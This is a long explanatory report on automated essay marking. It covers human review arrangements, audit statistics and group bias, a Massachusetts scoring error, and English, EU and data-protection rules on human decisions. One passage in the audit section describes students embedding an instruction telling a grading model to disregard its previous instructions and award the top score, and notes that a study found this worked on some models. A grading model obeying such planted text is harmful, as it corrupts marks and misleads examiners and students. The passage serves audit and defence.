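The quick check takes only 25 hours and puts every wrong result in front of an examiner, but it is also the arrangement that failed the history candidate. An examiner can't weigh up an essay in 90 seconds, so they have little to go on except the machine's mark. Quick checks make more sense for one-word biology answers, which an examiner can judge at a glance regardless of the machine's mark.

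Carefully checking every mark saves nothing, and even an examiner with ten minutes starts from the machine's mark. Williamson adds that disagreements ought to go to a second marker, which would cost still more. But he thinks this design is useful for research because the board could learn a lot from the results. A board might sensibly pay for it during a trial year.

Parallel marking avoids anchoring, because the examiner commits to a mark before anyone compares it with the machine's. *Assessing instructor-AI cooperation for grading essay-type questions in an introductory sociology course* (2025) recommends using disagreements between the instructor and the model to identify exams that need another look. Whoever settles a disagreement has to weigh the two marks, and the Greek results are a reason not to tell them which is the machine's. The design saves money only where an institution would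 otherwise pay two people to mark each script. Elsewhere it improves accuracy at extra cost, which a board may accept for a medical licence but not for a mock exam.

In a variation on this design, the same person gives both the first mark and the final one. In *Human-AI Collaborative Essay Scoring* (2024), ten trainee teachers and five experienced ones first marked 50 essays on their own. They then saw the system's score, confidence and explanation, and could change their marks. This protects the first mark from the system's influence, but not the revision, and it takes at least as long as marking without the system.

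Checking a random sample costs the board little money and gives it some information about the machine. It does very little for individual students, since examiners never see 950 of the essays in the example. With a 4% error rate, a sample of 50 also has roughly a one-in-eight chance of containing no wrong results. Williamson suggests that when the sample reveals a bad mark, the board might re-mark only the affected answers, provided it can explain what went wrong.

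The remaining design, which most vendors favour, has people read the answers that the machine marks with low confidence. *Pensieve Grader* (2025), which describes a platform for marking handwritten science and maths work, estimates that this saves 40% to 80% of grading time. Instructors are to review every low-confidence mark and a small part of the rest, typically about 5%. But the formula behind the estimate counts no time for checking confident marks that are correct, which in effect assumes that instructors can find the confident mistakes without checking the other confident marks. If they checked a random 5% of the confident marks, they would find about 5% of those mistakes. In the history example, the machine fails to flag 16 wrong results, and the examiners' extra reading finds only one of them.

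If people review only the marks that a machine reports with low confidence, they will miss any errors it reports with high confidence. Williamson warns that the confidence a current AI model reports need not match how often it is correct. An essay with an unusual opening, for example, might wrongly get a low mark that the machine reports with complete confidence.

A board could instead send every script near a grade boundary to a human marker, whatever the machine's confidence. *Reliability of Claude Code as an Agentic AI Grading System* (2026) reports a very high correlation, 0.97, between the AI's totals and human totals on a handwritten university exam. Yet for most papers the two could still differ by up to about two marks out of 20, enough to change the grade of a student near a boundary. The rule would have caught the history candidate, who was three marks short of a pass, if the board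 had counted three marks as "near". It would miss a good essay that the machine had marked ten marks too low. It is also awkward for A levels, whose boundaries are set too late to leave much time for a second reading.

Boards can also divide the work by criterion instead of by script. On a GCSE story, software might mark technical accuracy while an examiner marks content and organisation. A person would then read every story without seeing a machine's mark for its content. Williamson worries that the software and the examiner might both reward the same quality, so the board would have to design the mark scheme with the split in mind.

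### Checking when a student asks

The form of review that takes the least work is to wait for complaints. Heinrich, Baily and colleagues tried this in *AI-assisted grading and personalized feedback in large political science classes* (2025), with 271 students in four undergraduate classes. They excluded another class that had not followed the common method. The students wrote 3,080 short answers across 26 tests in 2023/24, and GPT-4 marked 88% of them.

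Before the model marked anything, the instructors wrote criteria for each question and marked about ten randomly chosen answers to it, with detailed comments. They put these marked answers into the model's instructions as examples, and the model marked the rest and wrote comments in the same way. Heinrich and colleagues reckon that this let instructors give classes of almost 70 the attention they would normally give a class a third or a quarter of that size.

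Any student could ask for a person to regrade an answer. The researchers call this a "fire alarm", a term from research on how the US Congress oversees government agencies. It describes oversight in which officials wait for someone to raise a problem instead of looking for problems themselves. Students asked for a regrade of 1.41% of answers, about 43 in all, and were slightly more likely to challenge an instructor's mark than GPT-4's. Only one request had any real effect, and in that case a person had made an error copying the model's output into the university's system.

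A low number of regrade requests is hard to interpret. Students never complained that a mark was too high. They knew that a regrade could lower their mark, which discouraged frivolous requests but perhaps some good ones too, and the researchers say that students at this university rarely contest grades anyway. The instructors and the model marked different answers, so the study doesn't compare their marks on the same work. Instead, it checked whether a student's mark on one answer fitted their results on other questions. Overall, the model and the instructors did about equally well on this, though the model did worse in two classes and better in one. Students were about two percentage points more likely to call the feedback helpful if a person had marked part of their test.

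The study is more encouraging about accountability. The instructor had explained the system at the start of term, chosen the criteria and marked other answers to the same question. An instructor who has done this can reread a disputed answer and defend or change the mark without having checked the other 3,000. The teacher with 300 history essays saw every one but was much less able to answer for any of the marks. However, the study covered short answers in ordinary classes, and a national exam would need someone else to take the instructor's role.

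### Can better design repair it?

Ben Green, a professor at the University of Michigan's Ford School, has made the best-known general case against relying on human review. Green (2021) surveyed 41 policies that require people to oversee government algorithms. He found that people mostly can't provide the oversight required, partly because of automation bias, the tendency to defer to a machine's output. He also found that, by relying on this oversight anyway, the policies make faulty algorithms look safe enough to adopt. Agencies and vendors can then escape accountability, while front-line staff take the blame for errors. Green also has a low opinion of review on request.

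In the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), Green says the people who oversee Google's decisions to ban Gmail accounts "are on a tight schedule" and have many cases to review. The history board's teacher also had many cases to review on a tight schedule, and employing that teacher let the board tell candidates that a human had checked every mark.

One objection is that better review arrangements could correct these faults. Reviewers could decide on a mark before they see the machine's, and they could train on examples of its typical errors. Green considers both and doubts that they are enough. In marking, deciding first counters anchoring almost by definition, but it also removes most of the savings.

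Two registered experiments could provide evidence on the cheaper remedies, such as explaining the AI's marks and training teachers. *How Context Shapes Teachers' Use of AI Grading* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2025) describes an experiment for about 1,500 teachers. Some see no AI mark, a comparison group the earlier study lacked. Others see an AI mark, either alone or with a sentence of explanation and a reminder of the rubric. Because some of the AI's marks are right and others wrong, the experiment could show whether an explanation helps teachers tell them apart or just makes every mark more persuasive. *Does AI training increase teacher productivity?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026), registered in February, describes a trial of AI training for teachers that includes grading scenarios with stricter and more lenient AI marks. Neither registry entry reports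 results.

Exam boards could test human review themselves by adapting the seed scripts they use to monitor examiners. They would plant deliberately wrong machine marks, some harsh and some generous, among those that reviewers check. Within a season, a board would know what share of the planted marks its reviewers caught, how that share changed with the time allowed, and whether it was lower late in the day. The board would have to correct the planted marks before issuing results, but finding out whether the review works is worth that small amount of extra work.

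This would go some way towards the oversight of institutions that Green proposes in place of human oversight. Before adopting an algorithm, an agency would have to justify using one at all and show evidence that any human review it plans will work. The public would then examine the agency's case through a democratic process and could reject it. Green was writing about government agencies, and English exam boards are not government departments, but Ofqual could demand the same evidence from them.

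Someone would still have to reread a disputed essay, but Green's approach changes who answers for the bad marks that reviewers let through. If a board knew from its planted errors that 90-second checks caught only half of the bad marks, it could still use those checks, but it could no longer blame the teacher for missing the rest.

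## How is an automated grader audited?

A board can plant errors to find out how well its reviewers catch a machine's mistakes. It must also audit the grader to find out whether the machine should be marking the exam at all. An audit tests the claim that the board may use these marks for this decision about these students.

If any part of the claim changes, the old evidence may no longer support it. An engine that marks homework well may be unsuitable for college entrance, and one that works on native speakers' essays may misjudge those of language learners. Williamson quotes Bennett and Zhang, who argued in 2015 that nobody can validate a scoring engine in general, only its use in a particular testing programme. Calling an engine "valid" therefore means very little unless the vendor says for what purpose and for which students.

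### From the skill to the decision

Suppose the history board audits its grader before using it again. The exam is still one essay, marked out of 40, with a pass mark of 20.

The auditors would start with the skill the board wants to test. The mark scheme rewards an argument supported by evidence, so they need to know whether the grader responds to argument and evidence or to things that tend to accompany them. They can read a feature-based engine's list of features and weights, but they have to run experiments on a language model. Williamson points out that, without further tests, nobody could rule out that a model had based its mark on only the first half of an answer. To check, the auditors could replace the second half of a strong essay with the second half of a weak one and see whether the mark falls.

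Auditors can have two examiners mark each essay independently, then compare how closely the grader agrees with the examiners to how closely the examiners agree with each other. They also compare the grader's average marks with the examiners', for all students and for each group of students.

All this evidence comes from one set of essays and the people who marked them. For a more independent check, the auditors could ask some students to write a second essay. If the grader is good, its mark on the first essay should predict an examiner's mark on the second about as well as another examiner's mark on the first would. The auditors could also compare the grader's marks with coursework or later college results. However, only candidates who passed go to college, so nobody learns how well the others would have done there.

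The last step is to check how grading errors affect decisions. An error of one mark can fail a candidate on 20 but is harmless to one on 33. Texas's 2025–26 policy addresses this by automatically rescoring reading tests that fall within one point of the next performance level, according to KSAT's *Requests to rescore STAAR tests triple statewide* (2026). Auditors should also examine how teachers and students react to the grader. If a rumour spreads that it rewards long words, some teachers will teach students to use them.

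### Three thresholds

The best-known framework for such an audit is *A Framework for Evaluation and Use of Automated Scoring*, published in 2012 by three ETS researchers, David Williamson, Xi and Breyer. (This is the David Williamson mentioned earlier, not the Williamson who wrote the Ofqual paper.) The framework uses five kinds of evidence: the fit between what the engine can score and what the test is for, agreement with human scores, links with independent measures, stability across tasks and versions of the test, and the consequences for test-takers.

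The framework also includes numerical limits, which Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2023), in *Exploration of the Proportional Reduction in Mean-Squared Error for Evaluating Automated Scores*, summarise:

- Agreement: the QWK, or the correlation, between machine and human marks should be at least 0.70.
- Degradation: the QWK between two humans, minus the QWK between machine and human, should be less than 0.10.
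- Standardised mean difference: the gap between the average machine mark and the average human mark, divided by the standard deviation of the human marks, should be less than 0.15.

The standard deviation measures how widely the marks spread around their average. If it is 6 marks, the third rule allows an average gap of up to 0.9 of a mark.

The rough rationale for the figure of 0.70 is that, at that correlation, one set of marks accounts for about half the variation in the other (0.70 squared is 0.49). That is a weak basis for deciding a college place, but the limits were for software working alongside a human marker. Under the framework, a board using software alone may need stricter ones.

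The rules work better together than separately. If two examiners agree at 0.90 and the machine agrees with them at 0.72, the machine passes the first rule and fails the second. The first rule can also be too strict for some subjects. The two examiners who marked Medly's mock GCSE English answers agreed at only 0.65, so they would have failed the first rule.

QWK has a further weakness, which is that it blames the machine for the examiner's mistakes as well as its own. ETS researchers have proposed another measure to get round this. Imagine that a very large number of examiners marked an essay, and call the average of their marks its true mark. Then

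PRMSE = 1 − (average squared gap between machine marks and true marks ÷ average squared gap if every essay got the overall average mark)

Proportional reduction in mean-squared error (PRMSE) is 1 for a perfect machine and 0 for one that does no better than giving everybody the average mark. Statisticians can estimate it if at least some of the essays have two human marks. Casabianca and colleagues mention one question on which an engine looked excellent by the older measures, with a QWK of 0.86 and a standardised mean difference of 0.01, but had a PRMSE of only 0.25. They don't explain the conflict. The low figure may have been a poor estimate, since samples with two human marks are often small, but a board that found such a result would have to investigate before using the engine.

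### Passing overall, failing one group

David Williamson's team recommended repeating the main checks for each relevant group of students. An invented audit of the history grader shows why. Two examiners mark 1,000 essays, 900 by students whose first language is English and 100 by students who learned it later. The human marks have a standard deviation of about 6.

| | All students (1,000) | First-language writers (900) | Second-language writers (100) |
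|---|---|---|---|
| Average human mark | 23.8 | 24.0 | 22.0 |
| Average machine mark | 23.8 | 24.3 | 19.6 |
| Standardised mean difference | 0.00 | +0.05 | −0.40 |
| QWK, examiner with examiner | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| QWK, machine with examiner | 0.77 | 0.77 | 0.71 |
| Students who fail on human marks | 238 | 204 | 34 |
| Students who fail on machine marks | 240 | 191 | 49 |

In the first column, the grader easily passes every test, and the number of fails is almost unchanged. But on average it gives second-language writers 2.4 marks less than the examiners do. That difference is 0.40 of a standard deviation, well over the limit of 0.15. Under the grader, 15 more second-language writers fail and 13 fewer first-language writers do.

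The auditors have to compare average marks as well as QWK, because calculating QWK separately for each group would not have exposed the problem. The machine marks most of the second-language writers too low but puts them in roughly the right order, so their QWK is 0.71, which is still above the limit and within 0.10 of the examiners' own agreement.

The gap does not prove that the machine is at fault, since the examiners may have been lenient towards learners. To check, senior examiners would need to reread some of the essays against the mark scheme. A gap can also appear because a machine avoids extreme marks, which raises the marks of low-scoring groups and lowers those of high-scoring groups. Auditors can allow for this by comparing students from different groups whose work examiners judged equally good. This effect can't explain the gap in the invented audit, because the group with the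 lower human marks got even lower marks from the machine.

Auditors can often find a scoring gap between groups more easily than its cause. Williamson describes a 2024 study in which Johnson and Zhang had GPT-4o score essays and also guess each writer's race or ethnicity. The model was better at guessing the writer's group than at predicting the human score, and the difference between its scores and human scores varied by group. Whatever helped the model guess seemed to be connected with the unfairness, but the researchers couldn't identify it.

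Small groups are hard to audit. In the invented audit, the gap between machine and examiner varies by about 4 marks from one essay to the next. With 100 essays, the average gap is accurate to within about 0.8 of a mark. With only ten, it would be accurate to within about 2.5, so a gap of 2.4 might be due to chance. The board could collect more essays from small groups, but only if it has thought of those groups and recorded who belongs to them.

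### High marks for nonsense

Critics of early essay-marking engines showed that long, grammatical nonsense could earn good marks. Agreement statistics had revealed little of this weakness, because the essays in those studies came from students who were trying to answer the question. In such essays, length and a wide vocabulary often go with a good argument, so an engine that rewards both can agree closely with examiners, but only until students find out what it rewards.

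The 2012 framework included a warning, which Williamson repeats, that students who know a machine will mark their work are very likely to write differently. A study that uses old essays, written for human readers, may therefore overstate how well the engine performs.

Newer software is not always harder to fool. Williamson cites 2023 work by Lottridge and colleagues, which found that engines built on BERT were easier to fool than older engines. They gave undeserved marks to essays with shuffled words, essays on the wrong topic, and nonsense on the right topic in complex language. Chatbot models are probably harder to fool with shuffled words, but because they can follow instructions, a student can try to cheat by adding a sentence to the essay that tells the model to disregard its previous instructions and award the highest score. Casabianca, McCaffrey and colleagues (2025) tried this on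 several models in *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications*, and it worked on some.

Auditors therefore need to write some bad essays. They might repeat one good paragraph five times, answer a different question well, or hide an instruction in the text. They should also include odd but excellent work, such as the history essay that opened with the view it went on to attack. An ordinary sample may contain hardly any essays like these, so a grader can get all of them wrong and still have a high QWK.

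If a board's only evidence is agreement, it can claim that the software predicts examiners' marks, but not that it rewards what the examiners reward. Some researchers think boards will have to accept some uncertainty about this. Ferrara and Qunbar, whom Williamson also discusses, would accept an engine if a significant portion of its features were explainable and relevant to the skill being assessed, and its marks were at least as accurate as human ones. This is a realistic standard for neural networks, but nobody has settled what counts as "significant". It would also be hard to apply to a prompted language model, which has no list of features to inspect.

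### Extra evidence for language models

ETS published a longer guide to best practice in 2022, mainly about human raters and engines trained on their marks. According to Williamson, it sets no single threshold for most statistics. Each testing programme has to choose and justify its own thresholds, based on how it will use the scores and what harm a wrong score could do. This is more sensible than applying 0.70 to everything, but it gives a board that likes its grader more room to pick a threshold the grader will meet. A board could guard against that by publishing its thresholds before it sees the results.

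Casabianca and colleagues want further evidence when the grader is a prompted language model. The testing programme should record why it chose the model, the exact wording of the prompt and what happened when it tried other wordings. It should score the same answers repeatedly over time and report how much the scores vary. Subject experts should compare the model's written reasoning with the mark scheme. The programme should also report what it can find out about the model's training text.

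Casabianca and colleagues tried part of this audit on essays from ETS's own tests, using an early version of GPT-4 with no marked examples. On GRE essays, its QWK with human raters was 0.76, which would satisfy the 2012 rule, while ETS's older engine, e-rater, reached 0.88. On the six-point scale, GPT-4 typically gave a point too many to essays that human raters had scored 1, 2 or 3, and a point too few to those they had scored 6. Casabianca and colleagues concluded that the evidence was too weak to report GPT-4's scores to candidates unless ETS combined them with human or e-rater scores. The results show that a grader can meet the limit for agreement and still misjudge the weakest and strongest candidates. The figures are of little use in choosing a grader today, because much stronger models have replaced that version and ETS was comparing it with its own product.

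The 2025 ITC/ATP guidelines are less detailed about language models and focus more on what happens once marking begins. They recommend that testing bodies review the grader's performance during and after each exam and have a procedure ready for errors and disruptions.

An audit on this scale takes a lot of expert time. Casabianca and colleagues warn that a ready-made model may therefore save less money than a testing programme hopes, even though producing the marks costs very little.

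### How 1,400 wrong scores came to light

Massachusetts tested automated scoring before relying on it. According to a memo to the Massachusetts Board of Elementary and Secondary Education (2019), the state first had an engine rescore one essay question from its 2017 tests and found very high agreement with expert human scorers. The engine then rescored close to 400,000 answers from the 2018 tests. Both trials took place after the state had reported the real results, so they didn't affect any child's score.

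The state's scoring of its MCAS tests still went wrong in the summer of 2025. *More than 1,000 MCAS essays scored incorrectly due to AI mishap* (2025), a Boston.com article, gives the fullest account. The state sends preliminary results to school districts and gives them time to report problems. In mid-July, a teacher at Reilly Elementary School in Lowell noticed that some students' scores did not fit their essays, and told the principal and district leaders. Wendy Crocker-Roberge, an assistant superintendent, reread three of the essays. Two scores seemed to be off by one and two points. The third essay had scored 0 out of 7, and she gave it 6.

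An essay of this kind earns up to four points for developing ideas and up to three for standard English, according to Massachusetts DESE's *Massachusetts Comprehensive Assessment System*. A zero means the child showed neither, and the teacher could see that this was wrong.

The district alerted the state education department, and Cognia, the company that runs the tests, investigated. About 1,400 of 750,000 essays, across 145 districts, had the wrong score. Cognia had those essays rescored, and the pattern of scores in randomly chosen batches of other essays was also reviewed. The department said that it had resolved the problem by early August. It described the cause only as a temporary technical issue, which is too vague for other states to know what to look for. It also said publicly that the problem affected one or two students per district, but 1,400 essays across 145 districts averages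 nearly ten per district.

The state already had people score 10% of the essays as a check. If it chose them at random, they would have included about 140 of the wrongly scored essays. The department has not explained why the check did not expose the fault before a teacher did. Staff may have been watching the overall agreement between human and machine scores, which 140 bad scores among 75,000 double-scored essays would hardly change, however wrong each one was. Crocker-Roberge suggested that 10% might be too few, but checking more essays would help less than investigating every large disagreement, since a single 0 from the machine against a 6 from a person is reason enough to look for a fault.

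In 1999 a statistician in Tennessee's education department noticed that two-thirds of the state's scores on a commercial test had fallen, and asked the testing company to look into it. Education Week (2003) reported that the company found a programming error that had produced wrong scores for about 250,000 students in six states. That error was large enough to show up in the state's figures, but the Massachusetts error affected fewer than two essays in every thousand. The person most likely to notice it was someone, such as a teacher, who knew how the child usually wrote. National exams in England don't have that check before results day, because examiners don't know the students and schools don't see the marked scripts until later.

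### Who can look, and who can act

| Auditor | Access | Independence | Power |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor | The software, its settings and the test results | Low, because it wants to sell the grader | Can repair the grader |
| Exam board or state education department | Scripts, human marks and final results, but the software only if the contract allows | Limited, because it chose the grader | Can correct marks and stop using the grader |
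| Regulator | Whatever it can require the board to hand over | Usually high | Can order the board to act |
| Academic researcher | What the others agree to share | High, unless a testing company pays for the work | Can publish |
| Journalist | Teachers, students and public records | High | Can publicise a problem and press for answers |

Vendors know the most about their engines and have the strongest reason to report good news. In *An Evaluation of Automated Scoring of NAPLAN Persuasive Writing*, the American company that makes the PEG engine reported that the engine's scores on essays from Australia's national tests were equivalent to human readers' on all ten criteria. That may well be true, but a school would want someone else to repeat the test. Education departments have a milder conflict of interest. An agency that has already told schools it will use an engine would be embarrassed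 to publish a bad result. The Texas Education Agency published its own evaluation, the *2024 STAAR Hybrid Scoring Study*, which uses exact agreement and QWK among its measures.

*Ethics, Privacy, and Transparency in AI‐Assisted Teaching*, a 2025 preprint, tried to audit Notegrade.ai, a grading tool for teachers, from its public web pages and policies. It found no published results for different groups of students, no error rates and no account of the training data, and it found that the terms of service place liability on users. Outsiders can't tell whether the company tested for bias and kept the results private or never tested at all. Either way, a teacher deciding whether to use the tool has no evidence of whether it is biased.

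This complaint is much older than language models. Education Week reported in 2003 that researchers at Boston College had called the testing industry "shrouded in secrecy", with companies releasing only pieces of their data. An executive at a test publisher replied that everything in the industry was very visible, including the tests and the scores. Both could be right, because a company can publish every score and still withhold the data an outsider would need to check them.

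Journalists rarely have the data to test a grader, but they can make an error public. The Massachusetts department confirmed its figures after the television station NBC10 reported the problem, more than a month after the state says it was fixed. In Texas, press coverage helped more districts learn that they could ask for a rescore, according to an official quoted in KSAT's *STAAR rescoring requests triple after more Texas schools question computer grading* (2026).

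Regulators are in the best position to combine access with independence. A regulator could keep a secret set of scripts that several senior examiners had marked, including second-language writing, unusual essays and deliberate nonsense. Any company that wanted a board to use its grader would have to run it on those scripts under supervision. The regulator wouldn't need to see inside the software, so the company could keep its trade secrets, and the company couldn't tune the grader to scripts it hadn't seen. The regulator would need to replace the scripts regularly, which would be expensive, but several boards could share the cost.

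### After an update

An audit applies only to the grader the auditors tested. In 2024 New Hampshire introduced new writing prompts for its state tests, with a wider variety of tasks, such as narratives. Cambium, which runs the tests, had not trained its scoring engine on the new prompts, so people scored the essays for the first time in at least five years (Gibson, 2024, *NH is pausing its use of AI to grade standardized test essays*). The state planned to use their scores to train the engine for later years.

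New Hampshire could expect to reuse its new prompts, but English exam boards would face the same problem every summer because their questions are always new. Williamson cites Schneider and colleagues, who recommend checking a grader on the actual questions in each exam, even if it has done well on similar ones. They admit this means having people mark some answers to every new question, which uses up much of the saving.

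The company that owns a commercial language model may change it without notice or withdraw the version an exam board has tested. Casabianca and colleagues consider such services unsuitable for tests that need consistent scores over many years. A board has more control if it runs a copy of the model on its own computers, though Casabianca and colleagues would still monitor it.

One recommended check is to have the model score the same set of answers in every scoring period. Suppose the average mark on the history exam falls from 24 to 22 in a year. The board can have the grader mark 500 of last year's essays again. If the marks are the same, the grader hasn't changed, and the fall must be due to the candidates or the question. If the marks are two lower, the grader has become harsher, and the board knows this before it issues any results.

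A matching average is not enough to approve a new version, since it might give one group higher marks and another lower marks. Before approving it, the board would have to repeat the group comparisons, the trick essays and the count of candidates who cross the pass mark. It should do the same after rewording the instructions, because small changes in wording can alter a model's marks. It also needs to keep to one version for a whole marking season, or two equally good essays could get different marks because the board processed one before an update and the other after it.

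If the new version fails these tests in June and the old one is no longer available, the board will need enough examiners to mark the exam by hand.

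## Which rules require a human decision?

An exam board in England would need human examiners however well its software performed, because Ofqual does not let AI be the only marker of a regulated qualification. Few other rules go that far. The European Union's AI Act will require people to oversee marking software, but not to do the marking themselves. European data protection law restricts fully automated decisions and often gives people a right to have a human review them. Elsewhere, an institution may only have to tell people that it uses a computer to mark their work.

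These rules differ on whether a person has made the decision in a case like the following. A university lecturer has a language model mark 2,500-word essays. The model gives one essay 38, two marks short of a pass. The lecturer looks at the screen for ten seconds, long enough to read about 40 words, and clicks "accept". The student fails a compulsory module.

### England: an assessor is a person

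Ofqual's rulebook defines an assessor as "a person who undertakes marking or the review of marking", which involves using criteria to judge what a student has achieved. For technical qualifications, Ofqual's *Marking and moderation (Conditions TQ9 to TQ10)* also requires competent assessors to do all the marking that schools and colleges don't do. These assessors must be trained before they start and have no personal interest in the outcome. Gateway Qualifications, an awarding body, concludes in *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners' work* that software can't be an assessor, because an assessor has to be a person who can make judgements.

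The definition is not conclusive, because under the same rulebook "person" includes companies unless the context suggests otherwise. A board could try to argue that it is the assessor and the software is its tool. That reading would be strained, since the rules about training and personal interest make much more sense for individuals.

If a person had to give every mark, scanning multiple-choice answer sheets would break the rules. Ofqual's policy on AI (2024) avoids this by not counting computer marking as AI if human experts have clearly set the marking rules and the software can't adapt beyond them. A program that gives a mark for "oxygen" plainly meets both conditions. An engine like e-rater is harder to classify because experts choose its features but a statistical procedure sets the weights.

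Ofqual first told the boards in September 2023 that using AI as a sole marker did not comply with its rules. The 2024 policy gives two reasons. The first is that the rules require human judgement in marking decisions. The second is precaution, since bias, mistakes and a lack of transparency could make marking unfair. Better software could weaken the second reason but not the first, which will apply until Ofqual changes its rules.

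Ofqual's *Using AI in marking* (January 2026) repeated both reasons. In July, Ofqual replaced the 2024 policy with a version that puts more emphasis on efficiency and growth. But its regulatory approach "remains the same", according to the notice reproduced in *Update to Ofqual's approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*, a post by BATOD, an association of teachers of deaf children.

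Boards may use AI to support human marking and check its quality. Sir Ian Bauckham, Ofqual's head, gave MPs the example of detecting unexpected patterns in an examiner's marks, according to Schools Week's *Ofqual boss 'signals anxiety' to DfE about AI in A-level coursework*. AI used this way can prompt a board to recheck a mark, but an examiner has still marked the work.

The rule is least clear when AI proposes a mark and a person approves it. The 2024 policy rules out AI as the "sole" marker, while Williamson says using it as the "sole or primary" marker would not comply. If an examiner accepts almost every suggestion, the AI is arguably no longer the sole marker, but it is surely still the primary one. Williamson leaves open how much human involvement is enough for accountability.

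The rule for teachers who mark coursework is much clearer. JCQ's *AI Use in Assessments* (2025), from the body that represents the main exam boards, lets schools decide whether teachers may use AI to help mark. The teacher must still review all the work "in its entirety", decide what mark it deserves regardless of the AI's answer, and take responsibility for the result.

This guidance dates from April 2025 but caused a row in November 2026. Will Van Reyk, director of innovation at a London private school, called it preposterous, according to Head Topics' *Ofqual and JCQ Guidance Allows Teachers to Use AI Chatbots*. He complained that teachers had no training in marking with AI and could use any chatbot they liked. JCQ replied that AI must never be the sole or primary means of marking. The Education Secretary, Lucy Powell, had told Parliament that AI had no place in marking students' work,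 which was stricter than the rules.

Some awarding bodies have gone further than JCQ on training. NCFE's *Using AI with confidence* requires schools and colleges to train assessors to use AI marking tools and to give guidance on what to do when an assessor disagrees with the software.

None of this applies to our lecturer, because Ofqual regulates about 240 awarding organisations but not the degrees that universities award. Universities' regulator in England, the Office for Students, requires assessment to be valid and reliable and degrees to be credible, but it has no rule that a person must do the marking. A university could therefore automate marking that an exam board would have to give to people, even though a failed degree module can matter as much as a poor A level.

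### The European Union: someone must oversee the software

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. Annex III, a list of high-risk uses, includes systems intended to evaluate learning outcomes at any level of education. It also covers systems that decide admissions, assess what level of education someone should receive, or watch for cheating in tests. Institutions may use these systems if they and their suppliers meet certain conditions.

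Some software on the list is exempt from these duties because it does not materially influence a decision. The Act's preamble gives the example of a tool that checks afterwards whether a teacher has departed from their usual grading pattern. But a tool that suggests a mark of 38 to a lecturer who hasn't yet marked the essay would be hard to present as harmless preparation. The European Commission has drafted guidelines on which systems count as high-risk, according to Paul Weiss' *Next Stop on the Digital Omnibus*.

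Most of the technical work falls to the provider, usually the company that sells the grader. It must:

- manage the risks and use suitable data to build and test the system
- document how the system works and make it keep logs
- achieve an appropriate level of accuracy, and tell customers what that level is
- design the system so that people can oversee it
- assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements before selling it.

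A school or university that uses the grader is a "deployer" and must follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the competence, training and authority to do it. It must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months, and tell students that it is using the system to make or assist decisions about them. Public institutions must also assess the system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it.

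An institution can unintentionally become a provider, with a provider's duties, if it changes a general chatbot's intended purpose so that the system becomes high-risk. A university that told its staff to mark with an ordinary chatbot could therefore be responsible for risk management and technical documentation. It is less clear whether the university would take on these duties if one lecturer pasted essays into a chatbot without telling anyone.

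For human oversight, the Act mainly requires that the people in charge be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, override it, stop it and remain aware of automation bias. Few laws name this bias so directly, but awareness may not be enough, since the Greek teachers who distrusted an AI grader still followed it. The Act does not require anyone to mark each essay independently.

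A student can also ask for an explanation under Article 86 if an institution bases a decision on a high-risk system's output and the decision significantly affects the student in a way they consider harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The institution must explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. The student could use the explanation to find out whether anybody had read the essay, but the article does not entitle them to a new mark.

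Most of these duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an EU amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence*, a notice from Slovenia's communications regulator, AKOS, confirms that the rules for high-risk systems listed in Annex III, including automated graders, will apply from 2 December 2027.

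The delay leaves some doubt about the right to an explanation. *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas, says the new date applies to sections 1 to 3 of the Act's third chapter. Those sections contain the duties of providers and deployers, but the right to an explanation is in Article 86, which belongs to a different chapter. A student might therefore argue that the right already applies. A university could reply that the right applies only to high-risk systems, and that the rule for classifying systems is in one of the postponed sections. The university seems to have the better argument.

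### Data protection: when has a machine decided alone?

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, already gives European students some protection. The EU's Court of Justice held in 2017 that exam answers are personal data, so the GDPR applies to them. Under Article 22, people have a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects or affects them to a similar degree.

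A mark on a weekly quiz would not normally be significant enough to fall under Article 22 of the GDPR. A fail that keeps someone from taking a degree probably would be, and European data protection authorities gave access to education as an example of a significant effect in their 2018 guidelines. Grades between those extremes are harder to classify, because a single essay mark may seem minor but still pull the student's average below a degree boundary.

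An institution may still let a machine make a significant decision if this is necessary for a contract with the person, legislation authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. If it relies on the contract or on consent, it must let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. Consent would be a weak basis for automated marking in a compulsory module, since students who fear the consequences of refusing have not agreed freely. A university would also struggle to show that automated marking was necessary when its lecturers could do the work.

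Much therefore depends on the word "solely". According to the 2018 guidelines, an institution can't avoid Article 22 by adding a person as a "token gesture". The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and consider all the relevant data. If someone routinely applies the machine's results without influencing them, the decision is still solely automated.

In December 2023 the Court of Justice extended the article to cover the production of some credit scores. A German bank had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA, a credit-rating company, supplied a poor score. The court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it, rejecting SCHUFA's argument that it had only calculated a number and that the bank had made the decision. The German court had found that a poor score led to a refusal in almost all cases.

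An exam mark can work in a similar way. If a testing company's software gives an applicant a language score and a university rejects everyone below a fixed threshold, the score has largely decided the outcome before admissions staff see the application. The company might then have to comply with Article 22 itself. The comparison is looser when the university runs the software and its own lecturer approves the mark, because the SCHUFA judges were concerned that people would lose protection if one company produced the score and another acted on it. That problem does not arise inside a single university.

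Besides Article 22, the GDPR's general duties of fairness and accuracy matter for grading. Norway's regulator relied on them when it objected to the International Baccalaureate's 2020 grades.

### The United Kingdom's new version

The UK kept the GDPR when it left the EU, but has since rewritten Article 22. Parliament passed the Data (Use and Access) Act in June 2025, and the new rules on automated decisions took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. Before the change, this idea appeared mainly in guidance.

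The Act does not specify how long a person must look at a case or how much they must read, so a lecturer can't yet find a definite answer in it. Anyone applying the test must consider, among other things, how far the decision relies on profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate or predict things about someone. Ministers can also make regulations specifying whether particular kinds of involvement are meaningful.

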